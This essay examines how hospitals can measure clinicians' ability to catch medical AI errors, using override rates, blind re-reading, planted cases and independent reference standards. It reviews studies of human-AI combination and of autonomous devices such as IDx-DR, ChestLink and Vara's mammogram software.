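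Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) kept this kind of record in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* when they asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, first unaided and then after seeing an AI's answers, 15 of which were wrong. The published percentages imply that the students ended up with the AI's wrong answer about 398 times. But they changed a correct answer to a wrong one only 59 times, so in at least 339 of the 398 cases they had already made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer. Baltay and colleagues count all 398 as overreliance, which greatly overstates the AI's influence.

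### Why an override rate of 2% says little

Without these records, a hospital can still count how often clinicians override the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists override rates among the things to monitor. They are easy to collect but ambiguous. In this invented example, two departments each review 10,000 outputs.

| | Good model, attentive reviewers | Poor model, inattentive reviewers |
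|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 180 | 150 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 20 | 50 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 15% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 850 |

Auditing only the overrides wouldn't reveal much of a problem either, since 90% of them were right in the first department and 75% in the second. But a random sample of 200 outputs that reviewers accepted would contain about 17 errors in the second department and usually none in the first.

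A change in the override rate can still be a useful warning. If the rate falls from 6% to 2% within a year and the software hasn't changed, the reviewers may have stopped looking carefully.

### Blind re-reading and planted cases

To find errors among the AI outputs that clinicians accepted, a hospital can have a second clinician re-read a random sample of those cases without seeing the AI's result or the first clinician's decision. This tests the first clinician's review on real patients under a normal workload, and the first clinician doesn't know which cases are in the sample.

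The drawback is that a good tool makes few errors, so a hospital must re-read many cases to find enough of them. If clinicians catch 60% of the AI's errors, a hospital needs 50 errors to measure that rate to within about 14 percentage points either way. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, finding 50 errors means re-reading 2,500 cases. Misses are rarer still. In the chest-scan example, finding 50 missed nodules would mean re-reading more than 74,000 unflagged scans. The re-reader will also overlook some of the faint nodules that the AI and the first clinician both missed, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high.

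A hospital can make up for the shortage of errors by planting test cases. It puts an old scan with a known answer and a wrong AI result into a radiologist's ordinary worklist and checks whether she corrects the result. If ten radiologists each get one planted scan a week for 50 weeks, the department has 500 tests, enough to measure its overall catch rate to within four or five percentage points. A radiologist who reads 40 scans a day would see one planted scan among about 200, too few to noticeably change how much disease she expects.

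The software has to remove each planted scan before it leads to a bill or a phone call to a patient. Staff should know that the programme exists and what managers will do with the results, since people who fear punishment may learn to spot the fakes. Reviewing planted scans takes time away from real patients, and the tests cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

Planting fake cases works badly on a ward, because a nurse would go to see the patient and find an empty bed. For length-of-stay forecasts, the team could record the discharge date it expects before seeing the AI's, and then the date it finally agrees on. Comparing these dates with the actual discharge date would make the forecast look more accurate than it is, because staff plan around the forecast. It would be better to use the day a doctor who hadn't seen the forecast judged the patient well enough to leave.

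### A reference made without the AI's help

A hospital measures its reviewers against a reference standard, which is the set of answers that experts have judged correct. If those experts can see the AI's output, they may repeat its mistakes. Suppose the AI misses 50 nodules and the clinician finds 20 of them, a catch rate of 40%. If the experts, influenced by the AI, also overlook 20 of the 30 nodules that the clinician missed, the hospital will count only 30 AI misses and report a catch rate of 67%.

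The study by Baltay and colleagues shows how much the choice of reference can matter. They first scored the students against the labels in the public collection that had supplied both the X-rays and the AI's training labels. Then a radiologist and two trainee radiologists regraded the images without seeing the old labels, the AI's answers or the students' decisions. The three graders placed 23 of the 50 images in an indeterminate grade between healthy and diseased.

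| Reference standard | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, 50 images | 60.4% | 65.3% | 48% |
| New panel, 27 clear images | 78.4% | 80.8% | 65% |

The catch rates are calculated from the published figures. The students made the same decisions in both rows, but their catch rate rose by 17 percentage points and the AI's benefit was no longer statistically significant in the main analysis. About half of the rise came from leaving out the indeterminate images and the rest from changes to the labels. Most of the AI's apparent benefit had come from the 23 indeterminate images, where the AI moved students' answers towards the original labels.

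This doesn't prove that the new panel was right. Its members often disagreed about the exact grade, and Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the AI and the original labels shared a tendency to miss disease. A hospital should keep the AI's output away from the people who set the reference, and report doubtful cases separately. Later evidence, such as a biopsy, is better still, but patients whom everyone cleared rarely have one.

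### How seldom anyone measures this

Most published evidence on medical AI doesn't address whether patients benefit. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of the AI devices cleared in the United States to registered prospective trials. Three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

Monitoring of AI tools after introduction is also patchy. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, call the evidence on monitoring methods sparse and varied. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* applied its checklist to two past AI projects. At launch, data governance and purchasing were more complete than staff readiness, local validation, and plans for monitoring and for stopping the tool.

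*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and early testing, but no study reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. In response, the review offers a six-point checklist that runs from design to maintenance.

Yesil's headline is stronger than this evidence supports, because a study may not mention an arrangement that the hospital has. The finding also concerns clinicians' continuing oversight of the tool, which is separate from reviewing individual outputs, and doctors at those hospitals may well have been doing that. Some hospitals monitor their tools closely, but a measure like the Mayo Clinic's weekly count of runs can't show whether the radiologists who review an algorithm's output catch its errors.

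## Can any clinical decision go without a clinician's check?

KHI tells Kansas hospitals that a clinician's review of every AI diagnostic output is "non-negotiable". Such a rule takes staff time and, more seriously, can make the final decisions worse. In several studies, AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians who used it.

### How review can add errors

Suppose a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases. A clinician who corrects half of its five errors but replaces three of its correct answers with wrong ones adds more errors than she removes. Review improves accuracy only if the share of correct answers the clinician overturns is below c(1 − a)/a, where a is the tool's accuracy and c is the share of its errors that the clinician corrects. The table assumes that c is 50%.

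| AI's accuracy | Share of correct answers she can overturn before review lowers accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

In the eardrum experiment described earlier, clinicians gave a wrong answer in roughly 8% of the cases that the AI had right, almost three times the limit for an AI that is 95% accurate. However, the formula counts all errors as equally bad, so a reviewer who catches one missed brain bleed may still be worth having even if the review leads to a few unnecessary scans.

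In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians working without it, but the researchers had written its prompts, and the physicians had not been trained to use it.

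The same year, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help where people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was more accurate. If that pattern holds, clinician review will help less as models improve.

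Studies of newer systems have found much the same. In the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI alone scored at least as well as physicians who used it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, found a larger gap. They had 250 physicians write treatment plans for difficult cases and scored the plans from 0 to 100 against requirements set by senior specialists. Physicians averaged 53 without help and 66 with an AI assistant, but the assistant's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians using it. The score measures what a written plan includes, and physicians may leave out steps they would take in practice. Some of the authors work for the company that makes the assistant.

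### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these disappointing results in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI, a model from 2019, agreed with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists more closely than 78% of the participants did. Its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to its own but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their average accuracy.

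To combine the AI's score with her own opinion correctly, a radiologist has to judge how much the score adds to what she has already seen. Suppose a faint shadow makes her think that a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia. The AI then gives a score that is, overall, three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. But the score reflects the same shadow, and among patients with such a shadow, it is equally common with or without pneumonia. It therefore gives her no new information, and her estimate should stay at 20%.

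If she treats the score as separate evidence, her odds rise to 3 to 4, a 43% chance. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight. Even that weight would take her to 25%. The radiologists trusted the AI too little overall and also counted shared evidence twice. In 22.5% of readings, this double counting pointed them in the wrong direction, and they did worse on those readings with AI than without it.

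Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case for one type of finding, cloudy areas in the lung. They found that even if missing one is extremely harmful, AI alone should decide about half the cases, and radiologists should read most of the others without seeing its answer. But the calculation covers only that finding, and a radiologist who reads the whole X-ray may also notice a broken rib. Also, 48% of the radiologists improved with AI, so a hospital might do better to find out which of its own staff benefit.

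### Devices that already decide alone

Regulators have authorised a few products as autonomous AI, which means staff act on the result without a clinician reviewing that case. The first was IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether there is more than mild disease.

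The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and 819 had both an AI result and a grading from a specialist reading centre. The software detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form, and cleared 556 of the 621 others. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%.

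Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm before any treatment. Those with a negative result should have another test in a year, and no clinician looks at their photographs in the meantime. However, fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, so for many the alternative to the software is no examination. A drawback is that the software looks for only one disease. It flagged only five of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma that an eye specialist would also have looked for.

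Retinal Physician lists three autonomous retinal screening systems with FDA clearance. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer instead of the clinician accepts contractual liability for this screening, an arrangement the paper calls exceptional.

Oxipit's ChestLink received a CE mark in 2022, which allows it to be sold in Europe. Oxipit says that when a chest X-ray shows no abnormalities, ChestLink reports it without a radiologist. Radiologists read the rest. Oxipit estimates that this could automate 15–40% of daily reporting.

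It is less clear who is responsible for ChestLink's errors. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that the instructions for radiology AI typically hold the professional using it responsible, which makes little sense when no professional has read the scan. Some people would blame the manufacturer and others the hospital. British hospitals can't yet use ChestLink this way, because medical radiation rules require a person to sign off every report.

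In September 2026, Vara (2026) announced the newest authorisation, a CE mark for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms by itself. At least one radiologist reads all the remaining mammograms. The certificate doesn't cover women with symptoms, and whether any screening programme may use the software will depend on national guidelines.

Vara's safety system tracks scanner changes, recall rates and cancer detection at each site, and Vara says it returns a site to full reading by radiologists if these move outside set limits. The system might have caught the problem with Philips mammograms in the Swiss simulation. But it would take much longer to detect a slow rise in missed cancers, because a cancer on an unread mammogram may not be found until the woman has symptoms or attends her next screening.

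The main evidence for the certificate is the PRAIM study, in which radiologists read every mammogram, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out. As described earlier, if radiologists had not read the mammograms tagged normal in the study's AI group, they would have missed 20 cancers but avoided almost 1,900 unnecessary recalls.

Nobody reviews the patients cleared by any of these devices. But clinicians in the experiments were often bad at catching cases the AI missed, so omitting this check may cause less harm than one might expect.

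American regulators are still cautious about radiology AI. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that in April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition to exempt four types of device from review before sale. The agency reasoned that clearance for one product doesn't show that a manufacturer will develop the next one properly.

### What a good trial result leaves open

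A device that did well in a trial may do worse in a particular hospital. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) used the software at a German diabetes hospital without using drops to widen the pupils or retaking poor photographs. Only 63% of 875 patients got a result, compared with 96% in the American trial, where staff could do both. Those without a result were much older on average.

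When the software gave a result, it rated the disease more severe than eye doctors did in 41% of patients and less severe in 5%. Overrating is the safer error, but it can lead to unnecessary referrals to specialists, whose time the software is meant to save.

At the same sensitivity, an AI's all-clears can be wrong more often in one place than in another. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI that sorts normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The last column of this table, calculated from the counts in the review, shows how often an all-clear was wrong in four of those studies.

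| Where the X-rays came from | Share abnormal | AI's sensitivity | Wrong all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa centres, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 96.2% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Several sites in India | 0.3% | 66.7% | 1 in 1,000 |
| General hospital, Singapore | 61% | 97.6% | 1 in 20 |
| Hospitals in Denmark | 72% | 99.1% | 1 in 13 |

Although the Danish study had the highest sensitivity, its all-clears were the least reliable because most of its patients had abnormal X-rays. Many abnormalities are minor, so a wrong all-clear isn't always dangerous. Autonomous reporting also saves less work in hospitals. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, AI could clear half of the normal X-rays, but only 29% of the X-rays were normal, so it could clear about 15% of the total.

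Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical practice. That seems premature, since only two of the 11 studies were prospective. The larger of the two, by Vasilev's own group, reports no false alarms among 575,549 X-rays, which is hard to believe.

Serious errors may also be too rare for a trial to detect. If researchers find none among n cleared scans, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Oxipit (2022) reports that ChestLink missed no critical findings in a test on 10,000 Finnish X-rays and cleared 36.4% of the normal ones. If about half of the X-rays were normal, it cleared around 1,800, so the true rate of critical misses could be as high as one in 600 cleared scans. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, someone would have to read about 30,000 cleared scans and find no critical misses.

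Better accuracy wouldn't settle every objection to autonomous AI. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* cites a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. The paper recommends that hospitals label AI reports and let patients opt out, which requires keeping enough radiologists to read those patients' scans. It also notes that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. An accurate AI report could still falsely reassure that patient's doctor.

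### Checking some outputs instead of all

A hospital can have clinicians check random samples, disagreements and the cases where an error would do the most harm, instead of checking every AI output or none.

Suppose AI clears 100,000 X-rays a year and is wrong on roughly one in 1,000. Radiologists who read a random 5% of the cleared X-rays would find about five of the 100 errors, so the sample would protect very few individual patients. But it would reveal a large problem fairly quickly. If a new scanner raised the error rate to one in 100, radiologists would find about four errors a month instead of one every two or three months. Reading some normal X-rays also keeps radiologists in practice at recognising them and gives trainees cases to learn from.

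The background check described earlier is one way to review disagreements between software and radiologists. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 X-rays with the reports that radiologists had already signed and found 5,289 discrepancies. A radiologist working for the vendor's service narrowed these to 47, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant missed findings, most of them lung nodules. The hospitals' staff had little extra work, but the vendor's radiologist reviewed about 150 discrepancies for each confirmed miss.

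A clinician should review the highest-stakes cases however confident the AI is, because a model can be confident and still be wrong. If Agarwal and colleagues are right, the clinician should usually read those cases before seeing the AI's answer.

### Four decisions compared

How much checking a decision needs depends on the harm an error would do, whether staff can undo it, whether anyone will later find out what the correct answer was, and whether the clinician has information the AI lacks.

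| Decision | Harm from an error | Can staff undo it? | Does the truth come out? | How independent is the human check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed-planning forecast | Too few or too many beds and staff | Usually within a day | Yes, the next day | Partly, since managers know about local events |
| Discharge | Relapse at home, or needless days in hospital | Partly, by readmitting the patient | Only for patients who leave | Very, if staff examine the patient and talk to the family |
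| Triage flag | An urgent scan waits too long | Only before the delay does damage | Usually, once a radiologist reads the scan | Very, if she reads it in full |
| Cancer diagnosis | A missed cancer or needless treatment | Often not | After a biopsy, or years later if nobody orders one | Very, if she reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer |

A bed-planning forecast doesn't need a clinician's check as long as it is used only for the ward as a whole. If a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of leaving tomorrow, that is little help in predicting whether any one of them will leave. But if they leave independently of one another, the total will be between 21 and 39 about 95% of the time. A manager can compare the forecast with the actual number every morning, which is a better test than having nurses review 100 separate probabilities. If a case manager receives the forecast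 as a target date for a particular patient, it becomes part of a discharge decision and does need a clinician's check.

Every discharge decision needs a clinician, who can find out things about the patient that aren't in the model's data. Outcomes are also a poor guide to the model's mistakes, because the hospital never learns whether a patient it kept for three more days could have left safely. In Europe, data protection law would make the decision hard to automate.

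Having a clinician check a triage flag before it takes effect would defeat its purpose. It makes more sense to let the software reorder the queue and to cap the waiting time for every scan, which limits the harm when the software misses something urgent. The hospital can then review how long the scans that turned out to be urgent had waited.

Whether a cancer decision needs a clinician's check depends partly on whether the AI is used to rule the disease in or out. Nobody should have surgery or chemotherapy because of an unreviewed AI output, and in practice a pathologist normally examines a biopsy first. The case for autonomy is strongest for clearing low-risk mammograms in a screening programme, where cancer is rare and women return every year or two. The programme should still test the software on its own mammography machines first, have radiologists read a random sample of the mammograms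 it clears, and check the AI's earlier result for every cancer found between screenings. A woman who has found a lump is much more likely to have cancer, so a radiologist should read her mammogram regardless of the software's result.
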